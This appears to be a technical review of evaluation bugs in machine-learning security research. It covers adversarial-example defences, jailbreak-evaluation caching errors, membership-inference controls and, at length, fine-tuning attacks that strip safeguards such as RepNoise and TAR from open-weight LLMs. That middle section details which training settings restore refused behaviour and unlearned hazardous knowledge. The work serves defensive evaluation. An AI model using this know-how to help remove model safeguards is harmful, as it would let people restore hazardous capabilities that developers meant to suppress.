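Sabre also appeared to become more accurate under attack. On a set of spoken commands, its accuracy was 83.57 per cent with no attack, 91.21 per cent under FGSM and 95.68 per cent under 20 steps of PGD. The Sabre team replied that the defence removes noise, which raises accuracy. Carlini answered that an attack that leaves the input unchanged would then be stronger than the attacks in the paper.

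Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, points out two more signs. A hundred steps of PGD did less damage than one step of FGSM, although more steps should help the attacker. The Sabre paper also reported a robust accuracy of about 30 per cent for adversarial training, the main rival method, on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where earlier work had found about 90 per cent. That error made Sabre's advantage look much larger.

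Researchers can apply the same kind of limit to their own attacks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for marked ballots, allowed several attacks to change every pixel by the full range. Robust accuracy should have fallen to zero, but under one attack it stayed at 16 per cent. The researchers took this as evidence of gradient masking rather than robustness, and worked on improving another attack.

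### Four versions of the Sabre code

Sabre's figures resulted from one line in the evaluation code, which wrapped the image-processing step in BPDA. That step already had a usable gradient, as the paper stressed, and the wrapper replaced it with a much worse one. When Carlini removed the wrapper, robust accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 fell below 5 per cent. Raising the number of attack steps from 7 to 100 reduced it to 0. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to 0.

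The Sabre team accepted that this attack worked, but said that the first code release was incomplete. They then released three more versions, and Carlini broke each of them with a small change to the attack:

| Version | Problem with the gradient | Carlini's change | Robust accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | Unneeded BPDA wrapper | Removed the wrapper | 0% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
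| Second | Faulty rounding function | Added a BPDA wrapper | 79% on MNIST, 0% on CIFAR-10 |
| Third, May 2024 | Rounding to eight levels | Skipped the rounding during the search | 0% on CIFAR-10 |
| Fourth, June 2024 | PGD steps raised accuracy | Reversed the direction of the steps | 4% on CIFAR-10 |

The second version rounded each pixel with a function that was supposed to have a useful gradient. For a scaled pixel value u and a small constant e, the code computed:

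u − [(1 + e)u − floor(u)] + (1 if rounding up, otherwise 0)

This simplifies to:

floor(u) − eu + (1 if rounding up, otherwise 0)

Between jumps, floor(u) and the last term are constant, so the slope is −e. The true rounding function rises with u, but the gradient in the code has the opposite sign. PGD therefore moved away from the adversarial examples.

The 79 per cent on MNIST in the second version came from rounding, which turned every pixel fully black or white. The attack success rate was 21 per cent against Sabre with rounding, while earlier work had reported 13 per cent against that kind of rounding alone. When Carlini rounded to one decimal place instead, his attack succeeded every time. For CIFAR-10 he had to train a model from the released code, because the team hadn't yet supplied one. They said the defence needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10 but didn't provide it for six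 weeks, even after Carlini asked the conference's programme chairs for help.

The third version came with a trained model that appeared to have 90 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD. One line rounded the inputs without providing a usable gradient, so the gradient was exactly zero. Carlini removed that line while searching for adversarial examples, then restored it to score them, so the final test ran on the complete defence.

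The team's explanations also changed. They first said rounding had always been part of Sabre and the paper had left it out as an unimportant detail. The fourth version of the code had no rounding, yet they said it matched the original experiments. Carlini ran it unmodified and got 100 per cent accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with the 93 per cent reported in the paper. He concluded that it couldn't be the code used in the original experiments. He doesn't explain why reversing the steps worked, though he suggests retraining may have made the gradients point backwards.

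### Perturbations that grew beyond the limit

Carlini was also on a team whose attack code contained an error, this time one that favoured the attacker. In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that gives a classifier several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. It collects predictions from many of the classifier's layers and combines them with a rule called CrossMax, which reduces the influence of any single very confident prediction.

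Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, found that this combination masks the gradient. In one test, they changed the classifier's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack from the original evaluation should have found one for every image, but it did so for only 60 per cent of them.

They then built a stronger attack in stages. The table gives the robust accuracies they first published, on 100 test images at ε = 8/255:

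| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradient over the defence's randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Continue the search on the full defence | 19.8% | 12.5% |
| Repeat that search in several rounds | 3.5% | 0.3% |

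*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports an error in an attack that ran in repeated rounds. Each round should have kept its changes within 8/255 of the original image, but every round after the first measured that limit from the previous round's output.

If a pixel's original value is 100/255, a correct attack can move it only between 92/255 and 108/255. In the faulty code, the first round could raise it to 108/255, the second to 116/255 and the third to 124/255. The largest changes Fort measured were 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four. With the default of 20 rounds, the change could reach 160/255.

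The grey-square argument from Sabre applies here too. After 16 rounds the attacker could change each pixel by 128/255, just over half the full range, which is enough to make every image the same shade of grey. An attack that can do this would defeat any classifier, so the near-zero accuracies aren't evidence that this defence was weak.

Fort noticed the problem when he tried to reproduce the attack with his own code, which tracked the size of the changes, and got inconsistent results. He then examined the attack team's private repository. Jie Zhang, the first author of the attack paper, agreed with Fort's assessment by email on 10 December 2024. Two days later Florian Tramèr, the senior author, publicly called the problem "an unfortunate mistake".

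In the corrected version of their paper, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues report these robust accuracies:

| Dataset | AutoAttack | Their attack, first version | Their attack, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62% | 4% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 1% | 14% |

Most of the original claim still holds, except that more than a trace of robustness remains on CIFAR-100. The attack still removes most of the robustness that AutoAttack had measured, and the error didn't affect the 60 per cent result that pointed to gradient masking, because that result came from the defence's own evaluation code. The corrected figures are fairly close to the 19.8 and 12.5 per cent measured before the repeated rounds, which suggests that the earlier stages caused most of the drop in robustness.

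Fort reports higher remaining robustness. In a preliminary test of his own attack within the proper limit, the defence kept more than 20 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100. He used a stronger model with all 54 layers of the classifier, while Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues attacked a demonstration version, so both results can be right. He also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. In a lecture, he showed the audience two altered images and a short list of labels, and most people chose the same wrong label as the model. Two images are very little evidence, and Fort was defending his own method.

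Saving the adversarial examples and checking them with a separate script would have caught this error. The check itself takes two lines:

```
largest_change = (adversarial - original).abs().max()
assert largest_change <= 8/255 + 1e-6
```

The script has to load `original` from the dataset. If it takes the starting image from the attack code, it can repeat that code's error and pass every example.

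### Cached outputs that belonged to other prompts

Long evaluations often stop partway, so scripts save finished outputs and continue from there when they restart. Luo and colleagues tested whether a score computed inside a model, meant to detect harmful prompts, also predicts which jailbreaks succeed. They found that their script had matched some saved outputs to the wrong prompts.

The team ran a short pilot, then replaced its prompt list with a longer one for the full run but kept the pilot's outputs. When the script restarted, it counted the saved outputs and continued from that position in the prompt list. It should have checked which prompt each output belonged to.

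Suppose the pilot has three harmless and three harmful requests, each in a plain and an attacked version, with the harmless ones first. It saves 12 outputs. The full run has five of each kind, or 20 prompts. The script finds 12 outputs and starts at prompt 13:

| Position in the full list | Prompt | Saved output used |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Harmless requests 1–3 | Harmless requests 1–3 |
| 7–10 | Harmless requests 4–5 | Harmful requests 1–2 |
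| 11–12 | Harmful request 1 | Harmful request 3 |
| 13–20 | Harmful requests 2–5 | New outputs, correctly matched |

The number of outputs is right and every output is normal text, so nothing looks wrong. Luo and colleagues found the fault while auditing their results table. The script scores each prompt separately with a fixed detector, so the same request should get exactly the same score wherever it appears. Some of these scores differed, and in each affected run they were shifted by exactly the number of positions expected from the change in list length.

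The error affected five of the 12 combinations of attack and target model, misplacing 240 responses and 320 scores. After repairing the data, the team recalculated 15 rows of results, one for each of five attacks under each of three judges. Ten rows did not change, mainly because most of the misplaced outputs were in the harmless half of the list, which those results don't use. The five that changed were the three GCG rows and one each for AutoDAN and AutoDAN-Turbo, two other jailbreak methods.

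Luo and colleagues report that the repair changes none of their conclusions. Their main finding is that the score tends to be lower for successful jailbreaks than for failed ones. The AUC was 0.220 in the main experiment, which used other prompts. The repaired GCG results support the finding slightly more strongly, with AUCs of 0.189 under Llama Guard and 0.264 under Qwen3. Before and after the repair, six of the 14 results they kept for analysis were significantly below chance.

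The result for TAP, another attack, under Llama Guard dropped out of those six, even though TAP isn't among the five rows that changed. GCG under Qwen3 replaced it. The team computes its confidence intervals by random resampling, so a borderline result could have moved in or out of the six for that reason alone.

The error did not affect the search for attack prompts, because that code saved each result under its request's identifier. Luo and colleagues changed the other stages to do the same.

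## Testing safeguards by fine-tuning an open-weight model

Once anyone can download a model's weights, its developer can't filter requests or cut off a user. Any safeguard has to be in the weights, which users can change by fine-tuning. A few steps of fine-tuning often remove the effect of ordinary refusal training. Several research teams have tried to build safeguards that last longer, and test them by fine-tuning the protected model and measuring whether the unwanted behaviour returns.

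These tests use fine-tuning as the attack, so a training bug can make a safeguard look more durable than it is. If the optimiser skips the weights it should train, or the script reloads the wrong checkpoint, the model being tested is still the protected one, and it keeps refusing harmful requests.

Faults that only weaken the training are harder to notice. Suppose a question has 40 tokens, its harmful answer has 60, and the script adds 100 padding tokens to match the longest text in the batch. If the code averages the loss over all 200 positions, the answer accounts for 30 per cent of them and the padding for half. The model still learns, but much of the training goes into predicting padding. Correct code can also produce a weak attack if the researchers try only a few settings and miss the ones that work.

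### Two safeguards and their original claims

RepNoise, a defence by Rosati and colleagues (2024), trains a model until its internal representations of harmful questions and answers resemble random noise. TAR (tampering attack resistance) starts with a model that already does badly on questions about a hazardous subject. At each training step, it simulates a short fine-tuning attack, then adjusts the pre-attack weights to make the attack less effective.

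*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined both RepNoise and TAR. Rosati and colleagues' original evaluation of RepNoise had found that a protected Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90 per cent of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, though they noted that high learning rates could break the defence. The TAR team had tested 28 attacks and claimed that their defence resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

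TAR's main test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge that stands in for knowledge useful in making weapons. The biosecurity part has 1,273 questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25 per cent. In a later version of their paper, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, report these accuracies for Llama-3-8B:

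| Model | Before the attacks | Average after the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU, an earlier method | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% |

In the RMU row, the same attacks restored most of the accuracy that RMU had suppressed, so a script that trained nothing can't explain TAR's low score. The score could still be low because these attacks work on RMU but happen to fail on TAR.

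### Running the same attacks again

Qi and colleagues began with the released models and the original teams' code. For RepNoise, they kept the data, training settings and scoring, and changed only the order of the training examples. The original code used a fixed order and always generated the most probable next token, so every run gave the same result. They reproduced the published scores with that order, then shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of the five runs, but at two of the three learning rates the most harmful run scored almost as high as the undefended model.

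They also ran three of the original TAR attacks five times each. The TAR paper reported that two of these attacks recovered nothing and that the third raised accuracy to about 45 per cent. In the reruns, each attack exceeded 60 per cent at least once, compared with about 71 per cent for the undefended model. Here too the published figures were within the range of the reruns, so the original team may by chance have got runs in which the attacks did poorly.

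Replacing the original training loops with Hugging Face's standard trainer made the attacks stronger and more consistent, and the RepNoise model became as harmful as the undefended one. Qi and colleagues write in their main text that only the trainer differed, but their appendix lists two further changes for RepNoise. They computed the loss on the answers alone, and they sampled the model's responses at random instead of always taking the most probable token. So we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from the trainer.

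For TAR, they also tried a learning-rate schedule that the original evaluation hadn't included. Under the original settings, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps and the loss jumped. Results varied widely between runs, and the attack occasionally failed. The new schedule avoided the jump, and accuracy recovered in nearly every run. This suggests that TAR made the model difficult to train under certain settings but left much of the knowledge in place.

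Fine-tuning on other material supports that reading. A small set of harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's willingness to answer harmful questions, and the TAR model's accuracy recovered after training on data that its designers had meant it to retain. Neither dataset should have brought the knowledge back if it had gone. The TAR result is a little less certain, because the test works only if the data contain nothing relevant to the questions, and the TAR team had found unwanted biology texts in an earlier version of that data.

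### Errors and untested choices

Some of these changes corrected faults in the code, while others tested settings that the original teams could reasonably have left out. According to Qi and colleagues, the RepNoise code had three faults. It computed the loss on every token, including filler tokens, as in the example above. About 75 per cent of the test questions also appeared in both the data used to train the defence and the data used to attack it. The code also selected harmful examples by single labels instead of a majority vote, which was necessary because the dataset repeats some questions with conflicting labels.

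The overlap could have helped either the defence or the attack. A defence trained on the test questions may work better on those questions than on others, and an attacker who trains on them may also do better on the test. Qi and colleagues built separate sets for training, attack and testing, with 699 test questions, and found no significant difference between the RepNoise model and the undefended one. They used their own trainer, under which RepNoise had already failed on the original data. The experiment therefore shows that RepNoise also fails without the overlap, but not how much the overlap affected the published scores.

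The TAR code specified shuffled data, but a later call to a library that distributes work across GPUs could replace the shuffled order with a fixed one or override the user's random seed. Someone who changed the seed and saw the same result could easily conclude that the defence was stable. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data before that call.

| Detail of the original evaluation | Kind | Evidence on its effect |
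|---|---|---|
| RepNoise: loss included filler tokens | Error | Not isolated from the other changes |
| RepNoise: test questions appeared in the other data | Error | Defence also failed on separate data |
| RepNoise: harmful examples chosen by single labels | Error | Not isolated from the other changes |
| TAR: shuffling could be lost | Probable error | With shuffling, all three attacks exceeded 60% at least once |
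| RepNoise: one fixed data order | Choice | Worst of five runs nearly matched no defence at two of three learning rates |
| TAR: limited set of learning-rate schedules | Choice | A new schedule gave consistent recovery |
| TAR: one question format | Choice | Accuracy of the first release rose from 24% to over 45% |

The experimental choices had the clearest measured effects. Using a fixed data order, for example, isn't a bug, and it makes an experiment easy to repeat. But testing one order isn't enough to show that no attacker can remove a safeguard, because an attacker could fine-tune on the data in a different order.

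Averaging results across attacks also hid a weakness. Two of TAR's 28 attacks used LoRA, and the paper's own results showed that these largely broke the defence. If two attacks restored accuracy to 70 per cent and the other 26 left it at 28 per cent, the average would be 31 per cent, just above chance, even though an attacker would use one of the two that worked.

### Question format and scoring

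The first TAR release seemed to have lost its knowledge of biology partly because of how the test asked the questions. The standard test gives the model a plain question and checks which of the letters A to D it considers most probable. Qi and colleagues added the token that normally marks the start of a text, the chat template, or both. These are the accuracies on the biosecurity questions, with no fine-tuning at all:

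| Question format | No defence | TAR, first release | TAR, second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| Start-of-text token | 73.2% | 39.8% | 24.3% |
| Chat template | 56.5% | 30.0% | 25.1% |
| Both | 50.2% | 35.4% | 25.1% |

With 1,273 questions, an accuracy near 25 per cent has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the rise from 24.0 to 39.8 isn't noise. The chat template lowers the undefended model's score, probably because a chat model tends to begin its answer with a sentence instead of the letter of an option. When GPT-4o or a person read the whole answer to identify the chosen option, the first TAR release scored above 45 per cent.

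### How the defences' authors responded

The TAR team released a second version after Qi and colleagues had finished testing the first. The team explained that biology texts had contaminated the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, making the unlearning less effective. At the team's request, Qi and colleagues used the second version for most of their tests, including the repeated fine-tuning attacks. Changing the question format no longer recovers the unlearned knowledge from this version, but fine-tuning still does.

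The second release also has problems that the original evaluation missed. It often produces garbled text when asked basic questions such as "What is microbiology?". It scores 4.8 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4 per cent for the undefended model. On one benchmark, it complies with 32.2 per cent of general harmful requests, compared with 22.2 per cent for the undefended model.

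The later version of the TAR paper makes narrower claims. Tamirisa and colleagues now describe resistance to "hundreds of steps" instead of 5,000, and 26 attacks instead of 28. They average over three repeats with different seeds and acknowledge that protection varies against LoRA-type attacks. They also cite the re-examination and thank several of its authors. Their attacks now run for 500 steps by default, while the reruns by Qi and colleagues used 1,000, so those reruns don't directly test the narrower claim.

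Averaging three fine-tuning runs can hide a successful attack. If one run restores accuracy to 65 per cent and two leave it at 27, the average is about 40 per cent, which looks like partial protection, but an attacker would keep the model from the successful run.

Qi and colleagues say they consulted both original teams to confirm that their reimplementations were correct, and they thank Rosati for feedback. They describe both defences as useful early work that may make attacks harder in some cases.

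### TamperBench

Each team had chosen its own attacks, data and scores, which made their results hard to compare. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) present a shared toolkit for such tests. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to eight billion parameters. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had released with a defence built in.

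Some attacks train the model on harmful or harmless data, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA. Others train it in a second language or add jailbreak phrases to the training examples. One attack manipulates the model's internal representations as it runs, without changing its weights. The toolkit runs 40 trials of each fine-tuning attack on each model, using the results of earlier trials to choose the training settings for later ones. The representation attack has fixed settings because it takes seven to eight times the computing resources to run.

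The toolkit scores harmfulness from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, a rubric that rates whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. It also measures general ability on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. From the 40 trials, it reports the most harmful model whose MMLU-Pro score fell by no more than 10 per cent of its starting value. Without this limit, the search can select a model that agrees to everything but has lost most of its ability. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59 to 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro when the search selected for harmfulness alone.

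For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two of its defended versions, at least one attack raised every model's harmfulness above 0.74. CRL is a defence that pushes a model's representations of harmful requests together.

| Model | Highest harmfulness, any attack | Average over malicious attacks, second scorer | MMLU-Pro before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| CRL | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
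| TAR | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The first column uses GPT-4o mini as the judge, and the second uses a smaller model trained to imitate the rubric. CRL and the undefended model both average 0.85 under GPT-4o mini. Under the smaller judge, CRL's average is 0.06 below the undefended model's, so CRL appears to help slightly only with that judge.

TAR performs best of the released defences, as its designers reported, but it had already lost more than half of its MMLU-Pro score before any attack. That damage may explain part of its low harmfulness score, since the rubric gives less credit to vague or incoherent answers. But TAR also refused more often than the undefended model after the attacks, at a rate of 0.38 compared with 0.10.

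The limit on lost ability may also favour TAR. A model that scores 0.45 can lose ten per cent of that, or 0.045, which is about twice the standard error of a score on 560 questions. TAR scores 0.18, so it can lose 0.018, about one standard error. Chance alone could therefore push some successful attacks on TAR past the limit and exclude them from the results.

These rankings don't contradict TAR's main claim, because that claim was about knowledge and TamperBench tests refusal. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported a modest benefit for refusal. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5 per cent against the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also found a modest benefit when they trained TAR themselves on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where average harmfulness under malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79. TAR had no effect on the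 two other models they tried.

Some defences also faced attacks that they weren't designed to stop. CRL targets manipulated inputs and representations, and Booster is designed for fine-tuning data that is mostly harmless. Hossain and colleagues tried a weaker attack with fewer steps and very little harmful data. After they tuned Booster's settings against it, harmfulness on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was still 0.82 or more for every defence they tuned in this way. Booster's original claim may be sound for the kind of attack it describes, despite the defence's poor ranking in the main table.

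### One toolkit for every result

A shared toolkit removes many accidental differences between papers. Every defence is tested with the same data, trainer, scoring and number of trials, and researchers don't have to write their own attacks on methods they hope will survive. Qi and colleagues recommend widely used attack code for the same reason. With more users, someone is also more likely to find a bug, and after fixing it the maintainers can rerun every experiment in the same way.

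But when experiments share a trainer, one undetected error can affect every result. If the trainer computed the loss on the wrong tokens, all the fine-tuning attacks would be weaker and all the defences would look better. The re-examination of TAR and RepNoise isn't a fully independent check on TamperBench, because it uses the same Hugging Face trainer. A fault in that trainer could make their results agree even though both are wrong.

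A shared error can affect some models more than others, so it can also change their ranking. TamperBench's MMLU-Pro script grades responses by looking for an answer letter. The TAR model failed to give one in 22 per cent of its responses, often writing out the option's text instead. When a language model graded the same responses, TAR's score rose from 18 to 24 per cent. The two graders agreed 98.4 per cent of the time for the other combinations of model and attack, so checking the script on a typical model would have revealed almost no errors.

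The toolkit's reimplemented defences bring a further risk, because a bug there could weaken a defence and make the attacks look stronger than they are. Hossain and colleagues checked each one, with mixed results:

- Booster lowered harmfulness after a LoRA attack from 0.18 to 0.03 on Llama-2-7B.
- TAR lowered it from 0.760 to 0.717, averaged over five attacks from the original paper.
- RSN-Tune, which trains selected neurons to refuse, showed no benefit. The original team's code didn't show one either, so the fault may lie in the method, the test or both versions of the code.
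- SDD, which aims to make a model useless after harmful training, had little effect at its published learning rate, so they used one 40 times as high.

The toolkit contains two versions of TAR, one copied from its original code and one from the code of another defence, T-Vaccine. The original simulates a 64-step attack with the AdamW optimiser, while the T-Vaccine version simulates a single step of plain gradient descent. A paper that reports TAR results from this toolkit therefore needs to name the version.

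### How large a difference has to be

Even without a bug, safety scores after fine-tuning can vary a lot between runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found "surprising variance" in the results of a safety benchmark after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that conclusions about fine-tuning can also change with the benchmark and the scorer, and that even a small setting such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, can have a substantial effect.

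No single threshold fits every experiment, because the variation between repeated runs depends on the model, the attack and the scoring. Researchers can estimate this variation by repeating the whole procedure with new seeds. Suppose the harmfulness scores from these repeats have a standard deviation of 0.10 and a roughly bell-shaped distribution. With one run of each model, chance alone would produce a difference of no more than about 0.28 in 95 per cent of comparisons. With five runs of each, the threshold for the difference in average scores falls to about 0.12. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the thresholds are about 0.06 for one run and 0.02 for five.

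Adding test questions doesn't replace these repeats. A thousand extra questions give a more precise score for one fine-tuned model, but they don't measure how much the score would vary between training runs.

Averages are also a poor guide when an attack either works or fails, as some of the TAR attacks did, so counting successful runs is more informative. After one failed run, a true success rate as high as 95 per cent still can't be ruled out at the usual 5 per cent level. The upper limit falls to 63 per cent after three failures in a row and 45 per cent after five. Ruling out a success rate of 10 per cent or more takes 29 failures in a row. An attacker who succeeds in 30 per cent of runs has an 83 per cent chance of at least one success in five attempts, so even a fairly low rate matters when the attack is easy to repeat.

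Several differences in TamperBench are small by this standard. Four of the reimplemented defences have average harmfulness scores within 0.04 of the undefended model on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and the reduction in the toolkit's own check on TAR was 0.043. Interpreting gaps this small would require repeating the full 40-trial search, because the search keeps the highest score and so favours lucky runs. Luck in training gives the attacker a more harmful model, whereas luck in scoring only makes the reported maximum too high. With 40 equally harmful models and a scoring error of 0.03, the highest score would be about 0.06 above the true value on average.

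## Control runs and tests before a result is reported

Repeating an experiment can repeat its bugs, so researchers also need runs whose results they can predict. A negative control should show no effect, and a positive control should show a known effect. If either gives the wrong result, the score of the defence being tested is weak evidence until someone finds the cause.

### Four models and one attack script

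A minimal test of a defence against membership inference uses four models:

- The base model is the negative control. It hasn't trained on the member texts during the study, so the attack's AUC should be near 0.5.
- An undefended fine-tuned model is a positive control. It has the same data and settings as the defended model, and the attack should work about as well as earlier research suggests.
- The defended model is the one under test.
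- An overfitted model is another positive control. It trains on the same members for many more passes, until it predicts them almost perfectly, and the AUC should be close to 1.

One script should load and attack all four models, with only the folder path changing between runs. The researcher should save the base model with the experiment's own save call and load it from disk like the others. In a LoRA study, this means saving an adapter before the first training step, when its matrix B is still zero. If the script fetches the base model some other way, the negative control doesn't test the loading code that the other runs use.

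The overfitted model is useful because researchers know the right answer in advance. Carlini describes an image-classifier defence, published at IEEE S&P in 2023, whose evaluation lacked this kind of check. The paper reported that attacks succeeded about 30 per cent of the time when the attacker could change each pixel by 2.5. Pixels range from 0 to 1, so a change of 1 is enough to turn any image into any other, and the attack should almost always succeed.

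With full fine-tuning, three passes over the training data can be enough to overfit the model, as in the corrected SOFT runs by Ertan and colleagues. LoRA usually needs more passes. Even a weak attack can succeed against an overfitted model, so the undefended model is a more demanding control.

The first row below shows a typical result from a working experiment. The other rows show results that should make a researcher suspicious. The AUCs are illustrative.

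| Base | Undefended | Defended | Overfitted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 | The code works and the defence removes some of the leakage |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | The script loaded the base model every time, training changed nothing, or the labels are scrambled |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | The undefended model trained too little to leak, so there was nothing to defend |
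| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 | The defence is nearly perfect, or the script loaded the base model in place of the defended one |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | The defence doesn't work, was switched off, or the script loaded the undefended model twice |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 | The "base" run used the undefended model's weights |
| 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 1.00 | Members and non-members differed before training |
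| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.00 | The score has the wrong sign |
| 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.90 | About a fifth of the listed members were missing from the training data |

The last row follows from the definition of the AUC. If the attack ranks every real member above every non-member, but a fifth of the listed members were not in the training data, the AUC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

Running the undefended model through the same code can expose a fault, as it did when Ertan and colleagues tried the released SOFT scripts.

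### Canaries inside the defended model

When the defended model scores the same as the base model and both positive controls pass, researchers can't tell from the AUCs alone whether the defence is perfect or the script loaded the defended model incorrectly, because the controls only show that the other models loaded correctly. Researchers can settle the question by putting a positive control inside the defended model.

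Researchers can use canaries to check that the attack script loaded the trained model. Canaries are texts added to the training data to see whether an attack detects them. If a defence rewrites training texts, as SOFT does, researchers can add a few hundred canaries after the rewriting step, so that the model trains on their original wording, and hold back a similar set for comparison. A high AUC on the canaries and a low one on the ordinary members would mean that the script loaded the trained model and the defence hid the members. If both are near 0.5, the script probably loaded the base model. The method doesn't suit differentially private training, which protects the canaries too.

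Canaries must be unusual enough for the model to memorise them. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, generated theirs by prompting a language model at a high temperature, which produces odd but mostly coherent text. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on the Enron email collection with 3,000 canaries mixed in, and held out another 3,000 for comparison.

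Each canary's score was its log-probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log-probability under the base model. If the script mistakenly loaded the base model in place of the fine-tuned one, the two terms would cancel and every score would be zero, apart from rounding, which would expose the error. With the plain loss as the score, the same mistake would produce ordinary-looking numbers.

Repeating some canaries more often than others gives a graded positive control. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), each canary is a prompt to complete a text with a private email address or phone number. The training data contains 800 canaries in six groups, each with a different number of repetitions, and another 1,000 are left out. A working attack should find the frequently repeated canaries more easily. If the scores don't rise with repetition, the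 attack is probably measuring something other than memorisation.

### Matching the loss to the training log

The attack script can also check directly that it has the right model, by computing the loss on some training texts and comparing it with a value from training. The round-trip test covers only the folder and software that someone tested, whereas this check can run before every attack:

1. At the end of training, while the model is still in memory, switch off dropout and compute the loss on 100 fixed training texts. Write the 100 values and their average to the training log.
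2. Compute the base model's loss on the same texts.
3. Before each attack, compute the loss again with the model that the attack script has loaded.
4. Stop if the new values don't match the log to within rounding, or if they match the base model's values.

The perplexities that the SOFT paper reports on arXiv papers correspond to average losses of 2.51 for the base model, 2.28 for the undefended model and 2.35 for the defended one. If the supposedly defended model had a loss of 2.51 on the same texts, that would suggest it was actually the base model. The gap of 0.16 between the base and defended models is far too large to be a rounding error.

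The loss a trainer prints during training isn't precise enough for this comparison. The trainer records the loss on each batch before the model learns from it, so the finished model usually has a lower loss on the same texts. Dropout also tends to raise the printed value. The averaging can differ too. If a text of 100 tokens has a loss of 2 per token and another of 900 tokens has a loss of 3, the average is 2.5 over texts and 2.9 over tokens.

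With a paraphrasing defence, the check must use the paraphrased texts that the model trained on. The loss on the original texts may stay close to the base model's because the defence is working.

If a defence changes the model very little, the average losses may be almost equal, so comparing the 100 values one by one is more sensitive than comparing averages. If training changed nothing, as in the Opacus failure, the values match both the log and the base model, and the script stops. But the check doesn't test whether the member labels are right or whether the attack computes its score correctly. It also can't detect training on the wrong texts if the log uses those same texts.

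### Judging a difference of 0.02

Even a correct experiment on a model that leaks nothing rarely gives an AUC of exactly 0.5. With m members and n non-members, the standard error of an AUC at chance is:

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

The formula comes from counting pairs. When scores have nothing to do with membership, every ordering of the m + n scores is equally likely. The number of pairs in which the member scores higher then has a variance of mn(m + n + 1)/12, a standard result from the Mann–Whitney test. The AUC is that number divided by mn, which gives the formula above. For 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members:

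√(2,001 / 12,000,000) = 0.0129

| Members and non-members, each | Standard error | Range for 95% of chance results |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.420–0.580 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.475–0.525 |
| 3,000 | 0.007 | 0.485–0.515 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.492–0.508 |

An AUC of 0.52 from 1,000 texts of each kind is only 1.5 standard errors above chance. A model that leaks nothing would have an AUC at least this far from 0.5, in either direction, about 12 per cent of the time.

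A difference of 0.02 between two models is even weaker evidence if each AUC comes from a separate sample of texts. The standard error of the difference is then 0.018, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 27 per cent of the time.

Using the same texts for both models makes the comparison more sensitive, because an unusual sample shifts both AUCs in the same direction. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.006, and a difference of 0.02 is well beyond chance. Researchers can estimate this standard error by bootstrapping. They draw new samples from the tested texts, with repeats allowed, recompute both AUCs on each sample and measure how much the difference varies.

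Reporting only the best of several attacks also inflates the result. With ten independent attacks on a model that leaks nothing, the highest AUC would average about 0.52. Most membership inference attacks rely on the same loss, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but a maximum of 0.52 is still poor evidence of leakage.

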